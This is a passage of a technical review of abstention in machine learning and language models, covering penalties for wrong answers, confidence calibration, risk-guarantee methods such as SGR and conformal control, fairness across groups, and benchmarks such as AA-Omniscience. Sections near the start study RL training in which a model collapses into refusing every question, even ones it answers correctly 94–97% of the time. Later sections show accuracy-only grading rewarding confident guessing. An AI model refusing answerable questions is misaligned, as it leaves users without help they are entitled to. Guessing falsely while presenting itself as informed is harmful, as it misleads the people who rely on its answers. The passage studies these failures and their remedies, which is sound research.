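
Che and colleagues also found a failure that does not need normalisation. Suppose a model answers a question with probability s = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is a raw score that training can change. The expected reward is s·m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected gain from answering. Many training set-ups also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and designers rely on it to prevent drastic changes. The combined push on v is

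s(1 − s)·[m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the original model's raw score.

The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The reward gradient and the pull back to the original model therefore both shrink toward zero as abstention becomes nearly certain. This happens with the order of the two models that standard training uses in the KL divergence. If the order were reversed, the pull would instead approach β times the original model's probability of answering.

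For a single question this does little harm. The direction of the push depends only on the bracket, which is zero at v = v₀ + m/β. If β is small, that point is well above zero for a question worth answering and well below it for one that isn't. The model can drift into refusing everything only under three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average q is below t.
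- The questions share a bounded confidence signal and a common offset, so training that discourages answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

The mean reward does not show whether a model is drifting into total refusal. Suppose λ is 4.5, 80% of the questions are hard, with q = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with q = 0.95. Answering everything earns −2.36 points per question on average, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns 0.15. A model that starts by answering everything and drifts into total refusal therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that the reward approaches zero roughly as 1/time, so the curve looks like ordinary training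 levelling off.

Che and colleagues tested this with a similar mix of short factual questions and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, which let them compute the exact probability that it would answer. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

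The rewards on the hard questions caused the damage. In a control run that ignored those rewards and kept everything else the same, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the original model was almost zero, as the formula predicts.

Che and colleagues also did a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its probability of answering easy questions fell to near zero by step 10 and stayed there for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end the median was back to 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. The theory allows for such a recovery but predicts that its timing is extremely sensitive to the details of the model, so a designer can't count on it.

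The puzzle experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues fit this account. Their λ = 0 model ended training with 84% of its answers correct. Answering everything at that accuracy would earn 0.52 points per question at λ = 2, but lose 0.76 at λ = 10 and 2.36 at λ = 20. Abstention took over, briefly or permanently, at those last two penalties. The puzzle runs used a version of GRPO without the division, so normalisation can't explain the shift to abstention.

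Why TruthRL didn't collapse is harder to explain. Che and colleagues suggest that its retrieved documents made answering everything gain points on average, and at λ = 1 that was true of the Llama model in the table. But without documents, models trained without a reward for abstaining got only 35% to 43% of CRAG questions right, so answering everything would have lost points. TruthRL still answered 34% of the questions with Qwen and 55% with Llama. If the training questions were equally hard, losing points on average isn't enough to cause a collapse. Collapse may also require the shared signal, since TruthRL writes its refusals freely instead of choosing between two symbols.

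A designer who trains this way can catch a collapse early by setting aside questions that the model answers correctly when forced to answer, and tracking how often it answers them when it is allowed to abstain.

### Train a confidence, and apply the threshold later

Che and colleagues address this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every training question and reports a confidence c, and the system applies the abstention threshold only in use. The reward is the same as in RLCR, the method that trains a stated confidence, except that correctness has twice the weight of the Brier score. Its slope with respect to c is 2(q − c), which doesn't fade when confidence is low, and the model continues to get feedback on whether its answer to each question was right. Under the other method, refusing a question always earns a reward of 0, however easy the question was.

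Che and colleagues require the weight on correctness to be above 1 because RLCR's weight of 1 gives a model almost no reward for attempting very hard questions.

On the same mix of questions, the small model's coverage of easy questions at the 0.82 threshold rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, and its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model, again in a single run, reached 0.98 coverage and a Brier score of 0.05.

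A proper score does not guarantee that training will reach the right confidence. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier score flat below the threshold, so that it no longer distinguished between confidences below it. The score was still proper, but at moderate values of β the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499 with a threshold of 0.75. This is a reason to be careful with scores that put all their weight on the thresholds a designer cares about.

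### Keep direct abstention, and repair the reward

He and colleagues kept the threshold in the prompt, which instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is at least p, but changed the training. Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty still affects training.

That creates a new problem, because the penalty p/(1 − p) has no upper limit. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is infinite, and a few questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore trains on targets up to 0.9 and multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, which gives

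- (1 − p)^b for a correct answer,
- 0 for abstaining,
- −p(1 − p)^(b−1) for an error.

This rescaling leaves the best decision unchanged. At p = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 and an error loses 9 when b = 0. When b = 1, a correct answer earns 0.1 and an error loses 0.9. RLEC starts with b = 0 to give a strong signal, then raises it steadily to 1 to keep later training stable.

He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 math and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target. Their reproduction of Wu et al.'s method hardly responded to changes in the target.

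Restoring the division made the abstention curves for different targets overlap again, which supports the diagnosis. But the curves also overlapped without the division when b was 1 throughout training. So removing the division is not enough to separate the curves. The rewards at high targets must also be large enough for the model to learn from them.

#### RLEC compared with RLCR

He and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below a target p. The table pools results from all eight benchmarks. The shortfall is how far accuracy falls below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The score is averaged over the same targets, with 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for an error.

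| Model size | Method | Accuracy when answering everything (%) | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RLCR | 57.4 | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion | RLEC | 57.4 | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 64.2 | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 64.1 | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLCR's shortfall at 4 billion parameters is less serious than it looks, because He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. A model that met every target up to 0.8 and declined every question at 0.9 would have a shortfall of exactly 0.090, even though it would be too cautious at the top target rather than overconfident. RLCR also has the better score at this size.

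At 30 billion parameters, RLEC leads on both measures, but RLCR scored higher on four of the eight benchmarks. With the benchmarks weighted equally, RLEC's entire lead in score comes from two tests of obscure facts, on which both methods scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference could reflect the two particular models rather than the methods. The two methods' risk–coverage curves were also close.

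RLEC offers finer control. On competition math, it responded to targets 0.01 apart, while RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 0.1. RLEC also needs no separate rule to withhold answers, but RLCR gives the user a stated confidence to inspect and reuse at other thresholds.

#### What neither side has tested

We don't yet know whether direct abstention is safe to train. Dropping normalisation isn't enough to prevent the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, because their full-model runs didn't use it. RLEC may have avoided the collapse because its questions were easy enough. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness rarely abstained on RLEC's test questions and still had an average score of 0.167. Answering every question would therefore have given a positive average score, so the first condition for collapse may not have held. RLEC also used no penalty for moving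 away from the original model, so it provides no evidence about how that penalty behaves.

Che and colleagues tested one family of models on mixes of questions they chose to meet the first condition. The models refused with a single symbol, and the researchers used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test free-form refusals or confidence that the model writes out. Training RLEC and a stated-confidence model on the same mostly hard questions, with several runs of each, would test the two remedies more directly.

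## Setting a threshold that holds in use

A threshold that kept errors under 1% on held-out cases may allow more errors on new ones, partly because the designer picked it for doing well on the held-out cases. A risk guarantee accounts for this by keeping selective risk below a target with a stated probability, as long as future cases resemble the held-out ones.

### A bound for one threshold

Suppose the designer fixes a threshold before looking at any labels. The model then runs on labelled cases it did not see in training, answers m of them and gets k wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the true selective risk with the value b that solves

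Σ C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true risk is b. At any higher risk, so few errors would be rarer still, so the true risk exceeds b with probability at most δ.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. For m = 300 answers and δ = 0.05, b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, so the risk is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. One error in 300 answers raises the bound to 1.6%. With three errors, the observed risk is 1% and the bound is 2.6%. In the ten-case table, one error in five answers gives an observed risk of 0.2 but a bound of 0.66.

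### Searching for the threshold

This calculation no longer holds if the designer tries several thresholds and keeps the best, because each one has its own chance of looking safer than it is. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), limits the number of tries and corrects for them:

1. Sort the n held-out cases by confidence, and set the threshold at the middle one.
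2. Compute the bound b for the cases at or above the threshold, using δ/⌈log₂ n⌉ instead of δ.
3. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Either way, move to the middle of the remaining range.
4. Stop after ⌈log₂ n⌉ tries.

With 1,000 held-out cases there are ten tries, so each gets a δ of 0.005. If the classifier then makes no errors in 300 answers, the upper bound on its risk is 1.75%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 528 answers without an error, compared with 299 for a single try at a δ of 0.05.

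The search assumes that risk rises with coverage. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that selective risk can also fall as coverage rises, so the search may not find a threshold that meets the target. SGR returns the last threshold it tries, so the designer should check that its bound is low enough. The correction also counts ten thresholds, but which ten are tried depends on the data. The correction is enough if the true risk rises steadily with coverage, but not in general.

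A safer method is to list the candidate thresholds in advance and divide δ by the length of the list. With 100 candidates, a threshold with no errors in 300 answers has an error-rate bound of 2.5%. Another method is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and apply the single-threshold bound to a second set, which needs no correction. If the threshold fails on the second set, though, another attempt needs fresh data or a smaller δ.

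Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with δ = 0.001 on three image datasets. In all 38 tests, the error rate on fresh images stayed below the bound. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, coverage (the share of images answered) fell from 65% at a target error rate of 10% to 49% at 5% and 26% at 2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also uses an upper confidence bound to set the threshold for a language model's answers.

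### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods need a smaller safety margin because they promise less. Conformal risk control, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply it to language models, picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of held-out prompts and α is the target. The added 1 allows for the next prompt, which might also get a wrong answer. With 999 prompts and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through up to 49 wrong answers.

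The method calculates the error rate over all prompts, including those the model declines, so it controls generalised risk, the quantity behind AUGRC. A model that answers 20% of prompts and gets a quarter of those answers wrong meets the 5% target, though its selective risk is 25%.

The guarantee also holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is taken over both the held-out data and the new case. An unlucky held-out sample can therefore produce a threshold whose true rate exceeds the target for as long as it is in use. With about 1,000 prompts and a 5% target, a formula from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues guarantees with 95% probability only that the true rate is at most 8.8%, though sharper bounds exist.

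For free-text answers, the guarantee applies to errors as measured by the grader. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand on a dataset with many long responses. Grading with a standard word-overlap score gave the wrong result for 45 of them. Asking the language model to compare each answer with the reference, with a suitable cut-off, reduced that to 4. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one on average, so a designer has to add that margin to the target.

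#### Controlling selective risk on average

The conformal proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Selective risk does not meet this requirement, and *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can then fail by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version that works. Each case has a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. In the ten-case table at t = 0.80, with α = 0.2, one error and five abstentions give an average loss of (1 + 5 × 0.2)/10 = 0.2.

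How well this works depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one held-out case is removed. If it moves by at most K places in the ranking, the average loss can exceed α by at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where E[K] is the expected value of K. Dividing this by coverage gives the possible excess in selective risk. K is small when the error rate crosses the target once and clearly. It is large when the error rate hovers near the target, as it can with a model that ranks its answers badly.

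Angelopoulos tested a 152-layer network on ImageNet with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated excess loss was only 0.006. Accuracy on answered images was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. A method that guaranteed the target with 90% probability was much more conservative. The correction is estimated by resampling the held-out data, and no one has yet proved that this estimate is always large enough.

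| Method | What stays below the target | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| SGR | Errors as a share of answers | With probability 1 − δ over held-out samples |
| Conformal abstention | Errors as a share of all prompts | On average over held-out samples |
| Angelopoulos's correction | Errors as a share of answers | On average over held-out samples |

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the error rate among answers from the false discovery rate in a batch of accepted answers and from the chance that a set of possible answers meets some condition. A guarantee on any of these limits an average over many cases, so it doesn't cover an individual case.

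### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum. Software then searches a database for molecules that could have produced that spectrum. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) used SGR to decide which of the software's identifications to accept.

The model predicts which of 4,096 chemical features the molecule has, then ranks up to 256 candidates by how well they match the prediction. An answer counts as correct if the true molecule is among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates. An ensemble of five transformer networks was correct for 17%, 36% and 57% of test spectra, respectively.

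They compared several confidence scores by normalised excess AURC, where lower is better.

| Confidence score | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best candidate | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Gap between the best two match scores | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Spread of probability over candidates | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Uncertainty about the chemical features | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

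The last score is nearly useless here, because a model can predict a molecule's features with high confidence and still fail to distinguish between two candidates that share them. Scores based on the candidates do much better. The probability assigned to the top candidate is a good choice and doesn't require an ensemble.

Jürgens and colleagues used separate validation data to pick a score for each task. They set the threshold on half of the test spectra, with δ = 0.001, and measured the results on the other half.

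| Target risk | Top 1: coverage (risk) | Top 5: coverage (risk) | Top 20: coverage (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none found | 7.7% (6.8%) | 15.5% (6.7%) |
| 20% | 5.1% (13.1%) | 15.0% (17.0%) | 42.5% (17.4%) |
| 30% | 8.7% (24.5%) | 28.1% (26.2%) | 64.9% (28.0%) |
| 50% | 18.3% (47.6%) | 55.8% (47.1%) | 99.97% (42.8%) |

Every threshold met its target, but a weak model can meet its target and still not be useful. To name the exact molecule with at most 20% errors, the system has to decline 95% of spectra. Returning a shortlist of 20 molecules is more practical, if a chemist can work from a list.

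The test is less independent than it looks because the 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, about six each. Jürgens and colleagues don't report whether they kept each molecule's spectra in the same half. If they split the spectra at random, most molecules would appear in both halves. The binomial bound also treats spectra of the same molecule as independent. Splitting by molecule and using one spectrum from each would make the test stricter but the sample smaller.

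The benchmark also always includes the true molecule among the candidates and caps each list at 256. Without that cap, 59% of the lists were longer, some with more than 20,000 candidates, and the top-20 success rate fell from 57% to 48%. Jürgens and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked answers on the longer lists, but not whether the old thresholds still met their targets.

### Inputs that differ from the held-out data

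All these guarantees require the held-out and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. A change of season, hospital or customer base breaks this. When their data had dates, Pugnana and Ruggieri tested selective classifiers on later cases. On a large set of loans, a classifier whose threshold was set to answer 75% of cases answered 85%. On another credit dataset, a classifier with the same target answered 68%. Each test set had tens of thousands of cases, so chance can't explain the differences.

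Calibration can also get worse, as in the earlier results for temperature scaling on corrupted images and for RLCR on unfamiliar tasks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a separate selector for the answers of Qwen3-14B. The selector raised coverage and lowered selective risk on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, but the paper does not treat this as evidence that it would abstain reliably on other datasets.

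The easiest check is to track coverage, because it needs no labels. If the expected coverage is 0.75, the share answered among 1,000 recent cases has a standard error of about 0.014, so a value outside 0.71 to 0.79, three standard errors either way, is worth investigating. But coverage can stay steady while risk rises if the model gives high confidence to wrong answers on a new kind of input, so the designer also needs to label a random sample of answered cases. If the target risk is 5%, 23 or more errors in 300 answers would be a clear warning, since a system that meets its target would make that many errors less than one time in twenty.

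*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) both address guarantees under changed inputs. A standard approach is to weight each held-out case by how much more common such cases have become. The designer has to estimate these weights, and weighting cannot help with kinds of input missing from the held-out data.

### Changed class frequencies

In Albzour and Lam's Pap smear data, 675 cells are abnormal and 242 are normal, whereas most cells in a screening programme are normal. Suppose a model answers 80% of cases in each class, and is wrong on 2% of the abnormal cells it answers and 10% of the normal ones. Its selective risk is 4.1% on a dataset with the same class mix as the Pap smear data, and 9.6% in a population where 5% of cells are abnormal. Coverage is 80% in both cases.

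The designer could detect this change by tracking the predicted classes, but not by tracking coverage. The share of "abnormal" answers would fall from 75% to 14%. If the designer knows the new class frequencies, they can predict the new risk by weighting each class's held-out results to match.

The confidences need correcting too. If cells within each class look the same as before, each cell's odds of being abnormal change by the same factor as the overall odds of that class. A cell with a 90% chance of being abnormal in the dataset has a 14% chance in the screening population. Without the correction, a threshold of 0.80 would accept the label "abnormal" for this cell, even though "normal" is far more likely.

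### Model updates

SGR's guarantee applies to one fixed classifier. Retraining changes the confidences, and a new temperature, a different prompt or different image preprocessing can change them too. In the ten-case example, squaring the confidences changed how many answers cleared a threshold of 0.80.

Before switching, the designer should run the new model on the held-out cases, count how many move across the threshold, and recompute the bound. The new model must not have been trained on those cases, a mistake that can easily happen if the team adds logged cases to its training data. Testing many versions on the same held-out set is also a form of searching, so δ has to cover all of them. When an outside company supplies the model and may change it without notice, the team can detect many such changes by running a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the confidences.

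### Groups that abstention helps less, or harms

A threshold can meet its target overall but fail for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. In one, models learn to detect fluid around the lungs partly from the tubes that doctors use to treat it. They then do badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may be undiagnosed.

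Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets but helped the worst group least. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the model recognises hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when the answer is correct and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. For two classes, they measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class, so 0 means a predicted probability of 50% and 1 means 88%. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

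| Average margin | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.88 | Coverage at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the second group, wrong answers tend to be more confident than correct ones, so a higher threshold removes correct answers faster than errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margins of this general kind, abstention helps a group whose accuracy is above 50% and harms one below it. Their remedy is to train for the accuracy of the worst group, which requires group labels during training. Once the groups were about equally accurate at full coverage, abstention helped all of them.

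A model may also abstain more often for some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing gaps. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether school pupils will answer maths questions correctly. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender category, but on 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions and does not consider it unfair. Even if that is right, older pupils still get predictions less often. Similar abstention rates across genders also don't show that the remaining predictions are equally accurate.

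*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that also withholds predictions that look unfair, which it identifies using readable rules and comparisons between similar people. Among the remaining predictions, this reduced the differences between groups in error rates and in the share of favourable decisions. A human reviewer can see why the system withheld each prediction.

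The basic check is to plot accuracy and coverage for each group as the threshold changes. A small group may provide little evidence, since even with no errors in 60 answers, the binomial bound on its error rate is 4.9%. Checking several groups at once requires a smaller δ for each. A group that makes up 2% of cases needs its own sample, because a random audit of 300 answers would include only about six of its members.

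## Testing language models that may say they do not know

Developers use scores on standard tests to help decide which language models to release and how to train the next ones. Most of these tests report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026) argues that this grading is one reason models keep guessing. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs.

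### Why accuracy favours guessing

Accuracy corresponds to an error penalty λ of 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a birthday that a model can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses gets about three right and 997 wrong, but its accuracy is still higher than that of a model that always abstains.

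Kalai and colleagues attribute the first appearance of these errors to initial training rather than to tests. In that training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text that has no true-or-false labels. Spelling follows patterns, so larger models stop making spelling mistakes, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones. Later training could teach it to decline questions it can't answer, but developers who keep whichever version has the highest accuracy will tend to keep versions that guess.

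OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row follows from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |

The older model, o4-mini, has an accuracy two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's but makes almost three times as many errors. The two models score equally at an error penalty (λ) of about 0.04, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. At λ = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, both worse than a model that always abstains, which would score 0.

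### Stating the penalty in the instructions

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions include a confidence threshold, t, and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) points per error. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, but usually just enough to discourage blind guessing. With five options, losing a quarter of a point per error gives a random guess an average score of zero. The confidence threshold for answering is then only 0.2, so a student with a 30% chance of being right should still answer.

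A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if the penalty for an error is λ = 1 and abstain if it is λ = 3, so the right choice is undetermined unless the instructions state the penalty. When they do, an examiner can check the model's behaviour by repeating the test at several thresholds t. Coverage should fall as t rises, and accuracy among the answers should stay above t.

OpenAI also argues that adding a few hallucination tests has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing, so the widely used tests need new scoring.

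#### Objections

No single penalty for wrong answers suits everyone, since a quiz player can tolerate far more errors than a pharmacist. Stating the penalty the test designer chose makes the test fair to the model, but someone comparing models still needs results at the penalty that matches their own use. It is therefore sensible to run the same questions at several penalties, although this takes more computation.

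Many models also hardly respond to an announced penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues found with 11 leading models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the researchers told Qwen3-14B to answer only when its confidence exceeded 0.65 or 0.85. It answered 79% of questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and 43% of those answers were wrong. A poor result like this has two possible causes. The model may estimate its confidence poorly, or it may estimate it well but fail to apply the threshold. Testers can help distinguish these causes by asking the model for its confidence separately and applying the threshold themselves.

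It is less clear how strongly public scores drive training. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy on one test evidently doesn't settle whether a model is released. But the correctness reward used in reinforcement learning gives the same incentive as an accuracy score and acts on the model directly, so changing the public tests would help only if developers changed their training rewards too. To test the influence of public scores directly, researchers could train one model twice, choosing among saved versions by accuracy in one run and by a score that penalizes wrong answers in the other.

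### AA-Omniscience: one point gained or lost

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a widely reported test that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without a search engine or other tools.

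One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. A second language model grades the reply. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. The net score is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and abstentions both count as 0. The penalty is therefore λ = 1, but the instructions don't state it. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that responds by answering only when it is at least 90% confident will decline many questions that would have gained it points.

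At launch in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring but note that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

#### Scores in late 2026

By the start of November 2026, scores were much higher on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

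The published figures are enough to work out how often Carbon and Fable 5.1 were right and wrong. The table also shows the scores, in points per 100 questions, that the same answers would get at other penalties. It leaves partly correct answers out of selective risk.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 24% |
| Score at λ = 0 | 59 | 68 |
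| Score at λ = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at λ = 4 | 40 | −20 |

Fable 5.1 is ahead of Carbon only when the penalty is below about 0.5. The last row needs some caution, because both models answered under the same vague instruction. If the test had announced a penalty of 4, Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions and scored above −20. Carbon's 59% may understate how many questions it could answer correctly, because it would probably have guessed right on some of those it declined.

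The same split appeared in April 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its net score of 20 put it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33. Those two figures for GPT-5.5 mean that 37% of its replies were wrong. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test, but accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two makes fewer errors.

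Much of the progress since 2025 came from models abstaining better. Of the questions GPT-5 didn't get right at launch, it answered 81% wrongly instead of abstaining. If Carbon did the same, its 59% accuracy would give a net score of about 25 instead of 54. This fits the claim that developers respond when a test penalizes errors, though they may have reduced errors for other reasons, such as user complaints.

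Small differences in net score between models mean little. Jackson and colleagues found that repeating the test on the same model gave net scores with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but that figure doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. For a model like Fable 5.1, the standard error from drawing 6,000 questions is about one point, so a two-point lead could come from the particular questions in the test. Memorised answers seem to be a smaller problem, since across 86 models, scores on the published questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on the secret ones.

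#### The hallucination rate is not selective risk

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined, whereas selective risk excludes declined questions.

Hallucination rate and the share of given answers that are wrong can rank models in opposite orders. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%, but Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's, so a user would find Haiku's answers no more reliable.

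A model can also have a very low hallucination rate because it declines almost every question. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model with only about a billion parameters is unlikely to answer many of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined nearly all of them. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% is more impressive because the model answered 59% of the questions correctly.

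Models that know little can still be useful if they abstain well. Jackson and colleagues suggest using them in systems with search tools, where a model that doesn't know an answer can defer to a search.

### Questions that nobody should answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a known answer, so the only reason to abstain is a gap in the model's knowledge. Users also ask questions that have no answer, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. For example, "How old was the president when the war began?" can't be answered until the user specifies the president and the war. The right response is to ask for those details, and a model can fail to do so even if it can correctly state every president's birthday.

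AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets from 2025, covers these cases, along with questions whose answers are out of date or a matter of opinion. In its tests, training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even on math and science questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The results come from models of that time, but they show that a model that does well on factual recall won't necessarily abstain well on these questions.

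If every question in a test is unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. The test therefore has to include similar questions that do have answers, and report coverage on those separately. It should also separate the reasons for abstaining, because the remedies differ. For example, more knowledge helps when a model doesn't know an obscure date, but not when the question leaves out a name needed to answer it.

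### A better score, calibration and a threshold

A single test result reflects how well a system ranks and calibrates its answers and where it sets the threshold. The October 2026 study of Qwen3-14B separates these three factors. The model wrote a short answer to each question, and every method then decided whether to release that same answer.

In the simplest method, the researchers asked Qwen whether its answer was correct and took the difference between its raw scores for the words "True" and "False". They used this difference as a measure of confidence, first unchanged and then after Platt scaling on 500 held-out questions. They also trained a separate selector with log loss to predict whether an answer was right. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

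A control tested whether the extra labels alone explained any improvement. It refit the original confidence to the same 8,000 labels, without letting the model learn anything new from the questions or answers.

The table shows the results on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions. Coverage and score are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers at both. At threshold t, a correct answer scores 1 − t, an error scores −t and abstaining scores 0.

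| Confidence | AUROC | Brier score | Coverage | Selective risk | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.779 | 0.314 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Original, calibrated | 0.779 | 0.189 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Original, refitted and calibrated | 0.779 | 0.189 | 20.1% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 0.154 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

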